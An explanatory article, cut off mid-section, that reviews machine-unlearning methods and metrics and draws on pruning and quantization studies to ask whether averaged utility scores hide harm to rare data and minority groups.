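# Does machine unlearning do hidden harm to rare data and minority groups?

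## What is machine unlearning, and how is its side damage usually measured?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer reflects some chosen part of what it learned, such as one patient's records, a series of novels or protocols for rebuilding a virus. Training a new model without the unwanted data would also work, but it takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Unlearning takes less, but it alters weights that the model also needs for everything else, so the model usually loses some other abilities. Researchers mostly measure that loss with averages, such as accuracy over a whole test set. An average can barely change even when the model gets much worse on a rare class, a small language or a minority group. Studies of model compression have found this pattern, and the question is whether unlearning produces it too.

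### Why make a model forget

Privacy law was the first motivation for machine unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover trained models as well as databases, though this reading is still disputed. Deleting a whole model because one person out of thousands objects would be extreme, so researchers have looked for a narrower remedy. In *TOFU*, a benchmark built on invented authors, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) expect such requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents. If they are right, the data a model has to forget for privacy reasons will often already be rare.

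Copyright is another motive. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested unlearning on the Harry Potter books and on BBC news articles, as stand-ins for works whose owners want them out. Then there is dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions that approximate what a person would need to know for a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and proposed unlearning as a way to lower a model's score on them. (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.)

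These motives do not all require the same operation. A deletion request covers particular records, but knowledge of how to make a toxin is spread over many documents, most of them harmless on their own. Bogen and colleagues warn against treating record removal and topic suppression as one task.

The vocabulary comes from the removal of records. The forget set is the data (or, more loosely, the knowledge) that the model is supposed to lose, and the retain set is the data whose influence it should keep. The original model is the model before unlearning, and the retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Most of the literature treats the retrained model as the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues put that phrase in quotation marks because a model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still be able to draw him from other things it learned.

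Exact unlearning removes all influence of the forget set. It requires retraining the whole model or part of it, as in sharded training (SISA), which confines each record to one piece of the system. Approximate unlearning adjusts the original model's weights to try to bring it close to the retrained model. Some approximate methods come with a proof of how close the two are. In the usual form of this guarantee, given in *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), the probabilities of any set of possible outcomes under unlearning and under retraining may differ by at most a factor of e^ε plus a small allowance δ. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning.

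A tight guarantee of this kind should also protect small groups, since it covers anything that can be computed from the model, including a group's accuracy. But the proofs depend on assumptions about training that complex models may not satisfy. Bogen and colleagues also note that nearly all such methods were developed for older supervised models and do not carry over directly to generative ones. For most unlearning done today, the side damage therefore has to be measured, because no proof limits it.

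### The common objective and three ways to fill it in

Most approximate methods minimise one loss with two parts:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss goes down as the model moves away from the forget set. The retain loss goes down as the model keeps its old performance or behaviour on the retain set. The constant λ sets their relative weight. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents this as the typical form, and *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) uses it for language models. Zhou and colleagues also argue that a fixed λ works poorly, because the two losses often push the model's weights in opposite directions and a constant weighting tends to cause too little forgetting or too much damage. Both losses are averages over examples, so the training objective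 has the same weakness as the scores computed after training.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. Training takes small steps that lower the model's prediction loss, while gradient ascent takes steps that raise it on the forget set. The forget loss is therefore the prediction loss with a minus sign. Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent alone and together with normal training on the retain set, a combination called gradient difference. The negated loss has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed for a simple classifier that an example keeps changing the weights by about the same amount at each step, even after the model has forgotten it. On the TOFU data, the model's general performance quickly fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

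**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** is their repair. Take an answer in the forget set, and let r be the probability that the current model gives it, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss is the average over the forget set of

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. As r shrinks towards zero the multiplier does too, and an answer that the model has already forgotten stops pulling on the weights. If β approaches zero the multiplier stays near 1 throughout, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

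**Activation perturbation** works on activations, the internal values a model computes on its way to an output, rather than on the output probabilities. The standard example is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues first described under the name CUT. In that first version, they computed a direction by taking the model's activations on a prompt telling it that it is a novice at, say, bioterrorism, and subtracting its activations on a prompt telling it that it is an expert. The forget loss is the squared distance between the updated model's activations on hazardous text and the original model's activations on the same text, shifted in that direction. The retain loss is the squared distance between the two models' activations on harmless text, taken from Wikipedia. They updated only three of the model's layers.

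### What the utility metrics average over

A utility metric measures how well the unlearned model still does what it should. For classifiers, the two basic metrics are retain accuracy, the share of retain-set examples classified correctly, and test accuracy, the same share on held-out data. Many papers also report the average gap, which summarizes the comparison with the retrained model in one number. Hsu and colleagues compute it as the mean absolute difference over four quantities: retain accuracy, test accuracy, error on the forget set, and the result of a membership inference attack, an attempt to infer whether a given record was in the training data. One method that combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set had differences of 0.72, 1.28, 4.53 and 4.32 points, for an average gap of 2.71. Each of the four quantities is already an average over examples, so none shows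 which examples changed.

Language models need other scores, because there is usually no single right output. TOFU has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, and the task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. To calculate "model utility", Maini and colleagues use three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and the world in general. For each set, they measure the probability of the correct answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one (ROUGE), and a "truth ratio" that compares a true answer with false ones. They combine the nine resulting numbers using the harmonic mean, which they say they chose so that a low score does not get averaged out.

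The harmonic mean makes the failure of a whole question set visible, but not the failure of a small group within one. If eight of the nine numbers are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.48. But if all nine start at 0.9 and the scores for one of the 180 retained authors drop to 0.1 on all three measures, the three retained-author numbers fall only to about 0.896 and model utility to 0.8985. Maini and colleagues generated the authors from attributes that include gender and birthplace, so the scores could easily be broken down by group.

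MUSE has a simpler utility score, the mean ROUGE over questions about the retained text. The retained text is other news articles for the news task and a fan encyclopaedia about the books for the Harry Potter task. For hazardous knowledge, the usual checks are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades the quality of multi-turn conversations. Li and colleagues reported that their method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. MMLU fell from 58.5% to 57.0% and MT-Bench from 7.33 to 7.20. By these measures the side damage was slight, but they also found that accuracy in two individual subjects, virology and computer security, had dropped greatly. If every subject counts equally, a 30-point drop in one subject lowers the MMLU average by only about half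 a point.

Practice has not changed much in 2025 and 2026. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes accuracy-based metrics as the most widely used. For classifiers, *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) and *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) summarise results by the average gap, and *Learning with Unlearning* (November 2026) still measures utility by retain and test accuracy.

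For language models, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) brought TOFU, MUSE and WMDP into one software framework and ranked eight methods on TOFU. They measured utility by combining TOFU's own score with a measure of fluency. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) takes the same approach, while *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses MMLU and the MUSE score.

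Some papers go beyond the usual measures. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) also reports accuracy separately on retained examples that resemble the forget set, and *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds fairness measures. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) searches for harmless questions that unlearned models can no longer answer.

### How an average hides a group

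Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in a small group. If a test has 10,000 items, 100 of which belong to some group, and unlearning cuts the model's correct answers on those 100 from 80 to 50, overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points if nothing else changes. When Hsu and colleagues retrained the same image classifier three times, test accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, so the group's loss would look much like ordinary variation between training runs.

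Average accuracy can completely hide a loss in one group if other groups gain enough. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, made CLIP, a model that matches images with text, stop recognising young women in photographs of celebrities. With one of their methods, mean accuracy on the three remaining groups rose from 54.5% to 82.8%, but accuracy on young men fell by 14 points in the same run.

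Two measures are commonly used to catch this. One is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model serves worst. In the example of 10,000 items, it would drop from 80% to 50%, assuming the other groups score higher. Measuring it requires correct labels and choosing in advance which groups to check. It is also noisy. With 100 items, the standard error is 4 or 5 points, so a 30-point drop is clear but a 5-point drop could be noise.

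The demographic parity gap is the difference in how often a model gives two groups a certain prediction, for instance how often it approves a loan for men and for women. With more than two groups, it is the largest difference between any two of them. Calculating the gap doesn't require correct labels, but it also doesn't measure accuracy, so predictions can get much worse for both groups while the gap stays at zero.

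Authors also use the name loosely. Haruna and colleagues define their gap as the largest difference between groups in how often the model assigns members to their own group, which in their set-up is accuracy. They include the forgotten group in the comparison. Erasing "young woman" reduces that group's accuracy to 0% by design, so the gap equals the highest accuracy among the remaining groups. The rise they report for one method, from 0.73 to 0.97, therefore partly reflects successful forgetting rather than harm to the remaining groups.

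### Deletion effect and method effect

Suppose a group does lose accuracy. There are two possible causes. The model may do worse because data that helped the group are gone, in which case a model trained from scratch without those data would do worse too. Or the unlearning procedure may have damaged something that retraining would have left intact. Write O(g), R(g) and U(g) for the accuracy on group g of the original, the retrained and the unlearned model. Then

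U(g) − O(g) = [R(g) − O(g)] + [U(g) − R(g)]

The left side is the total change. The first bracket is the deletion effect and the second is the method effect. Negative numbers are losses.

Hsu and colleagues published the figures needed to try this on overall accuracy. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and unlearned half of the training images of one class. Test accuracy was 94.76% for the original model and 93.30% for the retrained one. The deletion effect does not depend on the unlearning method, so it is the same in every row below.

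| Unlearning method | Test accuracy | Deletion effect | Method effect | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set only | 94.29% | −1.46 | +0.99 | −0.47 |
| Ascent on forget set, descent on retain set | 92.02% | −1.46 | −1.28 | −2.74 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 85.98% | −1.46 | −7.32 | −8.78 |

The top row probably shows the worst unlearning, even though its results look best. That model still classified every forgotten image correctly, whereas the retrained model got 9.47% of them wrong. A positive method effect can mean that the model still retains the data's influence, so a small total change for a group does not prove that the unlearning went well.

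The overall accuracy in the bottom row doesn't show how the damage is divided among classes. After gradient ascent, the model misclassified 61.37% of the forgotten images, about 52 points more than the retrained model did. The affected class makes up a tenth of the test set. If the error rate on its test images was also 52 points higher, that class would account for 5.2 of the 7.3 points of method effect, and the other nine classes would account for the remaining 2.1. This split is a guess, because the method may well have raised errors less on unseen images than on the images it was applied to directly.

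Some recent papers use measures close to this split but don't apply them to groups. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* uses a retain-accuracy difference, which is the method effect over the whole retain set with its sign reversed. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which studies removing unreliable participants' data from an engagement-recognition system, divides the total change by the deletion effect. A result of 1 means the method matched retraining on the score being measured.

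Evidence of harm to small groups has to be sorted into method effects and deletion effects because they call for different responses. A better algorithm can reduce a method effect, but it can't reduce a deletion effect unless it fails to delete the data. The other options for a deletion effect are to collect more data from the group or accept the loss as a consequence of honouring requests. A study that compares the unlearned model only with the original measures both effects together and can't tell them apart. Haruna and colleagues could not separate them because their methods edit a ready-made classifier and they had no retrained model for comparison.

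For language models, how hard it is to build a reference model depends on the task. TOFU's reference model takes little compute to build, because it only requires repeating a short fine-tuning run without the data on the forgotten authors. For hazardous knowledge, someone would have to decide which pages of a vast corpus are relevant, remove them all, and repeat the original training. Li and colleagues instead compared their unlearned models with the originals, so the loss in virology could be damage from their method or a loss that any model without knowledge of bioweapons would show.

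## What did pruning and compression show about harm that averages hide?

Compression makes a trained model smaller or reduces the computation it needs. Like approximate unlearning, it changes the weights of a model that already works, and engineers usually check the result with an average, but it deletes no training data. *QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of bias in compressed language models, notes that quantization, one of the two main techniques, changes only the numerical precision of the weights. Because no data is deleted, if a group does worse after compression, the procedure caused it, apart from the ordinary variation between training runs.

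### What the two techniques change

**Pruning** sets some of a network's weights to zero, and the share of zeros is called the sparsity. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, assuming they matter least. Wanda, a popular method for language models, multiplies the size of each weight by the usual strength of its input signal and removes the weights with the lowest products. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as layers. Engineers can prune gradually during training, which lets the remaining weights adapt, or all at once afterwards.

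**Quantization** stores each weight in fewer bits. For a weight w, a step size S and an offset Z, the stored whole number is

q = round(w/S) + Z

and the model then computes with S × (q − Z) in place of w. If S is 0.1 and Z is 0, a weight of 0.234 becomes 2 and comes back as 0.2. Eight bits allow 256 different values and four bits only 16, so over the same range the 4-bit steps are 17 times as wide and the rounding errors grow accordingly. Most quantization happens after training. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding while the model is still learning, so that the weights can compensate.

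None of these rules takes account of which groups depend on a given weight.

### Blond hair in celebrity photographs

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and four colleagues studied which examples a network gets wrong after compression. They compared a population of compressed image classifiers with a population of uncompressed ones and picked out the images for which the label chosen by most networks differed between the two. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2024) reports that the losses in that study fell on a small subset of classes while overall performance held up.

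Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, then looked at groups of people. They trained networks to label the celebrities in CelebA, a large set of face photographs, as blond or not blond, with 30 networks for each level of compression. Accuracy was 94.73% without pruning, 94.81% with half the weights gone, 94.07% at 90% sparsity and 93.39% at 95%. By that measure, 19 out of 20 weights were nearly free to remove. The error rates for separate groups, which they averaged over ten networks, looked like this (the gender and age labels come with the data set):

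| Group | Error, unpruned | Error, 95% pruned | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30% | 6.61% | 1.31 | 25% |
| Men | 2.37% | 2.95% | 0.58 | 24% |
| Women | 7.15% | 8.92% | 1.77 | 25% |
| Younger people | 5.17% | 6.23% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Older people | 5.73% | 7.78% | 2.05 | 36% |
| Younger men | 2.28% | 2.47% | 0.19 | 8% |
| Older men | 2.50% | 3.73% | 1.23 | 49% |

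The clearest difference was by age. Errors on older men rose by half, while errors on younger men barely changed. Women's error rate rose three times as much as men's in percentage points, but both rates rose by the same proportion.

Hooker and colleagues emphasized false positives most, meaning non-blond people whom the network labels blond. The false positive rate rose from 0.93% to 1.39% for men (a relative increase of 50%) and from 4.12% to 4.39% for women (6%). They linked the difference to the scarcity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. That link is less direct than it sounds, because the men falsely labeled blond are *not* blond, and CelebA has many non-blond men.

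Pruning increased false negatives for both blond men and blond women. The networks recognised 37.35% of blond men before pruning and 32.08% after it, compared with 80.91% and 73.22% of blond women. Blond women, the more common group, lost more percentage points (7.7 against 5.3), but blond men lost a larger share of their initial correct classifications (14% against 9.5%). The study therefore shows uneven damage behind a steady average, but its support for the claim that the rarest group loses most depends on which of several reasonable measures one uses.

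Accuracy was also a poor guide to how much pruning had changed the predictions. At 30% sparsity, accuracy was 0.02 points higher than without pruning, but the majority label had changed for 555 images. At 90% sparsity, it had changed for 3,229. Images with rare attributes were over-represented among those whose majority label changed.

### When pruning adds little bias

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, used the same photographs and the same type of network, ResNet-18, but got a much milder result. Hooker and colleagues had removed the same share of weights from every layer, whereas Iofinova and colleagues ranked all the network's weights together, so layers with more expendable weights lost more. They also trained for longer, and most of their networks learned all 40 of CelebA's labels at once instead of blond hair alone. Average accuracy over the 40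 labels rose from 90.4% without pruning to 91.0% with 90% of the weights removed, and was still 91.1% with 99.5% removed.

Their main measure was bias amplification. If women make up 80% of the people wearing earrings in the test photographs, but 88% of the people the network labels as wearing earrings, the amplification is 0.08. In the networks that learned all the labels together, bias amplification rose slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity and more steeply after that.

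Pruning made very little difference to bias amplification in networks trained on a single label, the kind Hooker and colleagues had used, but those networks already had a lot of it. For the label "oval face", amplification by gender was about 0.15 in the unpruned single-label network and 0.04 in the unpruned joint one. Overall, an unpruned single-label network was roughly as biased as a joint network at 99.5% sparsity. A before-and-after comparison can therefore show little change because the starting model was already biased.

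I think this only partly contradicts the earlier study, because amplification measures how predictions are divided between groups, and a network can make more mistakes on older men without changing that division.

Iofinova and colleagues show that a network can lose 90% of its weights without becoming noticeably more stereotyped, given a good pruning rule and enough training.

Even so, their pruned networks under-predicted rare labels. Without pruning, the joint networks assigned the less common value of a label about 90% as often as it occurred. At 99.5% sparsity, this fell to 81%, although accuracy was no lower than before pruning. The share of uncertain predictions roughly doubled over the same range. Resetting the decision threshold for each label removed almost all the bias amplification up to 90% sparsity. Correcting by hand the 5% of images that the *unpruned* network was least certain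 about cut mean bias amplification at 99.5% sparsity by 23%, so the damage was partly predictable before pruning.

### Eighteen ways to compress BERT

Gee and colleagues studied the same question in text. They took BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often fine-tune as a classifier, and tried 18 settings: seven smaller models trained to imitate a larger one (distillation), four levels of pruning, three kinds of 8-bit quantization and four changes of vocabulary. They ran each setting with five random starts and measured worst-group accuracy on three data sets.

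In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or neither. The groups combine the right answer with the presence of a negation word, and the smallest has 1,521 of about 206,000 training examples. In CivilComments, the model flags toxic online comments, and the groups depend on toxicity and on whether the comment mentions an identity such as "Muslim" or "female". The minority groups there are the toxic comments. A few of the results, in per cent:

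| Version of BERT | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.58 | 64.06 | 92.96 | 52.22 |
| Pruned, 20% setting | 82.08 | 61.24 | 92.80 | 56.64 |
| Pruned, 80% setting | 78.78 | 52.64 | 92.76 | 52.94 |
| Quantized after training (dynamic) | 76.74 | 58.48 | 92.48 | 36.96 |
| Quantization-aware training | 79.44 | 57.26 | 92.50 | 60.24 |
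| Smallest distilled model | 64.90 | 19.26 | 92.04 | 54.26 |

On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell in 16 of the 18 settings, but on CivilComments it rose in 11. Gee and colleagues suggest that the full-size BERT overfits the CivilComments data and that a smaller model generalises better, though they did not test this directly.

The two quantized versions, which both use 8-bit numbers, differ by only 0.02 points in average accuracy on CivilComments but by 23 points in worst-group accuracy. Someone choosing between them by average accuracy could easily pick the one that misses most of the toxic comments in one group.

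The third data set, of US Supreme Court opinions, provides weaker evidence. Worst-group accuracy fell in 17 of 18 settings, in several of them to zero, but five of the 22 groups have only three to six test cases. In a group of three, one changed answer moves accuracy by 33 points.

### Cancelling shifts in large language models

Research on today's language models mostly measures stereotyped answers rather than accuracy. Much of it uses BBQ, a set of questions about pairs of people. Half of the questions are ambiguous because the text gives no way to know which person the question is about, so the right answer is "can't be determined" and picking the stereotyped person is a mistake.

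Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, ran the largest of these studies. They quantized ten models in five ways each and compared the 50 results with the originals, answer by answer, on 13 data sets. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant change in 11.4% of the aggregate bias scores, with rises about as common as falls. Where the aggregate did not change significantly, many answers still did: 13–14% flipped on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% on a set of multi-turn conversations. (An automatic classifier judged the conversations. On two other sets of generated text, Hua and colleagues found that many of the changes it flagged were false alarms.)

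Hua and colleagues' paper is the primary source for a result that other papers now repeat, that bias scores barely moved across 50 quantized models while single groups shifted by up to 18.6%. The numbers are real, but the summary mixes them up. For instance, *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) gives the change in aggregate scores as −1.1% to +1.6%. Those two figures are group results from BBQ. They are the changes in biased answers about short people and about men, averaged over all the models. The extremes are a rise of 18.6 points for men in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and a fall of 14.1 points for short people in the largest one. Hua and colleagues' introduction places both in the same model, which their results section contradicts. Within the largest Qwen 2.5 model, averaged over its quantized versions, the shifts were +7 points for men and −10.3 for short people.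 Those are still large shifts in opposite directions, but the spread is 17 points, not 33. The most extreme of many noisy comparisons will also look dramatic even if little is going on.

The original model's uncertainty explains much of the flipping. Answers it was very unsure about flipped 10–20% of the time, while confident answers flipped less than 2% of the time on most data sets. On BBQ, the scoring method gave the "can't be determined" option almost no probability, and the models' uncertainty clustered at the value expected from an even split between the other two options, so many of these answers were close to coin tosses before compression. More severe compression changed aggregate scores more often, with significant changes in about 2% of cases with 8-bit quantization and 9–13% with the 4-bit methods. Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones.

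Rath and Maliakkal tested pruning on three models with 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions. When Wanda removed half of Mistral-7B's weights, perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3.5%, but the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%. The share rose in all five categories tested, from 17 points for age to 30 for socioeconomic status, so the harm that perplexity hid was broad. With half their weights removed, the other two models had much worse perplexity (by 47% for Gemma and 28% for Phi), but their stereotyping did not change. With 70% removed, all three models gave stereotyped answers 33–41% of the time. Guessing among three options gives 33%, so much of that is probably broken models choosing at random.

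Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, provide the main evidence against uneven harm. They tested four models under seven quantization settings and found that quantization mostly affected groups similarly. For example, the difference in accuracy between sentences about men and about women generally changed by less than 3 points. Gaps changed more when the models wrote out decisions in words. When Llama 3.1 8B had to say whether a described person had a high income, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 6.1 points for the original model. With a quantization method called GPTQ, the gap was 13.8 points at 8 bits and 0.2 at 4 bits. It seems unlikely that milder quantization would double the gap and harsher quantization would nearly eliminate it. The researchers ran this 200-prompt test only once, so chance may explain much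 of the pattern.

Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that the conclusion can depend on the type of test. Quantization appeared to reduce bias in tests that compare the probabilities of a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped sentence, but to increase it in tests of generated answers. They traced the apparent reduction to the models becoming less certain of both sentences.

The newest work has not settled whether quantization makes models more or less biased. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) reports that one 4-bit method raised the rate of biased answers by 3.2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and lowered it by 1.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter version. In the SmolLM2 family, all five methods lowered the rate in the smallest model and raised it in the next size up. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement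 in the literature to studies that test a single quantized version, and part to aggregate scores in which opposite changes cancel out.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report such a cancellation in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, after applying 11 compression methods to three models. In Llama 3.1 8B under one 3-bit method, stereotyped choices rose by about 6 points in sentences about men and fell by about 4 in sentences about women, leaving the overall score near zero. Their most extreme results for single groups need more caution. A 37.5-point rise in stereotyping about people with Down's syndrome has a 95% confidence interval from −17.3 to +74.4, so the data are compatible with no change.

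### Rare facts and smaller languages

Wu and colleagues also tested whether compression erases rare facts first. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions sorted by the popularity of their subjects, and calculated retention by dividing a group's accuracy after compression by its accuracy before. Retention was higher for rare facts than for popular ones. When they pruned a fixed number of weights in every small block, retention for rare facts was 23 to 40 points higher than for all facts together, and retention for popular facts was 4 to 14 points lower. Accuracy was still highest on popular facts because they had started about 30 points ahead.

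Part of this could be arithmetic. Let a be the original accuracy on a group, l the share of right answers that compression spoils and k the share of wrong answers that it happens to put right. Then

retention = 1 − l + k × (1 − a)/a

Retention, which is accuracy after compression divided by accuracy before, can be higher for groups that start with low accuracy even when compression treats all groups alike. If compression spoils 30% of a group's correct answers and corrects 2% of its wrong ones, retention is 73% for a group that starts at 40% accuracy and 88% for a group that starts at 10%. Wu and colleagues also counted spoiled answers alone, which avoids this problem, and rare facts still fared better. After 5% of Llama's layers were removed, the model had lost 19% of the rare facts it had known and 38–40% of the others. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. These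 results are the best direct evidence that rare data need not suffer most, at least in proportion to what the model knew before.

By the same count, models under mild compression gave wrong answers to 22–35% of the PopQA questions they had answered correctly before, even though standard scores hardly moved. The average hid most of this loss because gains on other questions offset it.

There is less evidence for smaller languages. Alshehhi, Sharshar and Guizani (2025), in *Towards Inclusive NLP*, compressed 11 models and tested them in English, Arabic and Kannada, a language of southern India with little training data. Most of the models were already near guessing in Kannada, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. At 40% sparsity, the strongest exception, BLOOMZ-7.1B, lost 3.1 points in English (7% of its starting accuracy), 4.8 in Arabic (12%) and 2.7 in Kannada (8%). Arabic lost the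 most by both measures, so the ranking does not follow the amount of training data. With 8-bit quantization, the same model's accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points in all three languages.

### Pruned speech recognition

The most recent group-by-group study comes closest to the scenario that worries people. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, built a transcription system from Whisper, a speech encoder, and a language model, with a small trainable connector between them. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time and retrained the connector each time. Then they measured the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra words per hundred spoken, on 26,417 recordings from speakers who had reported their ethnicity. With the largest encoder, which has 32 layers, some of the results were:

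| Speakers | No layers removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 8 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 16.3% | 26.5% |
| White | 20.6% | 20.1% | 22.7% | 31.7% |
| Native American | 21.5% | 19.0% | 22.1% | 33.5% |
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 34.3% | 51.0% |
| Everyone | 21.6% | 21.1% | 25.2% | 37.6% |

Removing two layers lowered the overall error rate by half a point but raised it by 0.9 points for Black speakers, the only group with a significant increase. They were the largest group in the test, with 30% of the recordings, so an average can hide losses even in a large group.

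Kolluri and colleagues are fairly careful not to overgeneralize. The hidden loss appeared only with the largest encoder. With the two smaller ones, the first cut raised the overall error rate by 2.3 and 10.8 points, so the damage was visible in the average. On a second collection of English recordings, speakers with Indian and South Asian accents had about 1.4 times the error rate of American speakers both before and after pruning. The headline result is also uncertain because they trained each version of the system only once, and their significance test accounts for the choice of recordings but not for random variation in retraining the connector. A difference of 0.9 points might not appear in a second run. The widening of the gap between Black and Asian speakers, from 13.5 points to 24.5 with eight layers removed, is much harder to attribute to chance, but by then the average had also become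 much worse.

Fine-tuning helped the best-served speakers most. After removing ten layers from the system, Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains only a small number of parameters. Performance recovered by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 points for Black speakers.

### What the harm depended on, and which measures caught it

A compressed model can behave differently from the original even when its average performance holds steady. The evidence for this is solid, since it comes from images, text and speech, and from teams that otherwise largely disagree. The stronger claim, that compression preserves accuracy for the majority by sacrificing it for minorities, has not held up as a general rule. It fits the results for older men in CelebA, the rarer groups in MultiNLI and Black speakers in one speech test, but not those for CivilComments, rare facts in PopQA or Kannada.

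The severity of compression matters most. Eight-bit quantization after training usually had little effect, although it badly hurt BERT's worst group on CivilComments. Four-bit methods changed several times as many scores as eight-bit quantization. Image networks could reach 90% sparsity with little harm under good conditions, whereas language models could be harmed at 50%. The most dangerous range seems to be intermediate compression, which does damage that the average does not yet show. Within that range, the compression method and any later training also matter.

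Average accuracy, perplexity and overall bias scores all hid harm that finer measures revealed. Error rates for each group were enough to reveal it in CelebA and the speech study, as was worst-group accuracy for BERT. When groups' results changed in opposite directions, researchers had to record the direction of each group's change. When answers flipped both ways within a group, only comparing answers to the same questions before and after compression revealed the changes. The original model's uncertainty helped predict which answers would flip, without requiring group labels.

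## Why might unlearning harm rare data, and where does the comparison with compression fail?

Compression harmed some small groups but not others, while average performance stayed steady. Whether to expect the same of unlearning depends on why this happened. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the most developed explanation, and most of its mathematics is not specific to pruning.

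### Steep gradients and sharp curvature

A group's loss depends on every weight in the model. The gradient of that loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. It can be pictured as an arrow that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, with a length equal to the steepness in that direction. Curvature measures how quickly the steepness changes as the weights change.

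Write a for the gradient of a group's loss in the original model, and v for the change that pruning makes to the weights. If v is small,

change in the group's loss ≈ a·v + ½ v·Hv

where H is the table of second derivatives, which holds the curvature. The dot product a·v is positive when the two arrows point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they are opposed. Tran and colleagues turn this into an upper limit. If v has length d and the group's sharpest curvature is c, then, leaving out terms of order d³, the group's loss can rise by at most

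‖a‖ × d + ½ × c × d²

where ‖a‖ is the length of the gradient. Pruning changes the weights by the same d for everyone, so groups with long gradients and sharp curvature have the most to lose.

Small groups can easily have long gradients. Training stops roughly where the average gradient over all the data is zero. If two groups make up 99% and 1% of the data, then 0.99 times the majority's gradient plus 0.01 times the minority's must equal zero, so the minority's gradient is about 99 times as long and points the opposite way. The limit on curvature grows with the model's uncertainty. For a yes-or-no classifier, it contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 when the model gives both answers equal odds and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident.

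Tran and colleagues checked this on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs, with a network that labels ethnicity. White people made up 42% of the sample, and a catch-all group called "Others" made up 7%. The smaller groups had larger gradients, as predicted. As pruning increased, accuracy on white faces held steady or rose, while accuracy on "Others" fell sharply.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this explanation. The formula gives only an upper bound, and a group with a steep gradient may also gain if the weights happen to change in a direction that lowers its loss. The proof about group size covers only two groups. With five, as in UTKFace, only the weighted sum of the gradients has to be zero, so a small group could have a small gradient. The groups in that test were also the labels, so a pruned network that predicted "White" more often would have produced much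 the same result. In another test, which used a smaller network and grouped people by age but kept ethnicity as the label, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 17.9 points with 30% of the weights removed to 13.4 with 90% removed.

### The same expansion for an unlearning step

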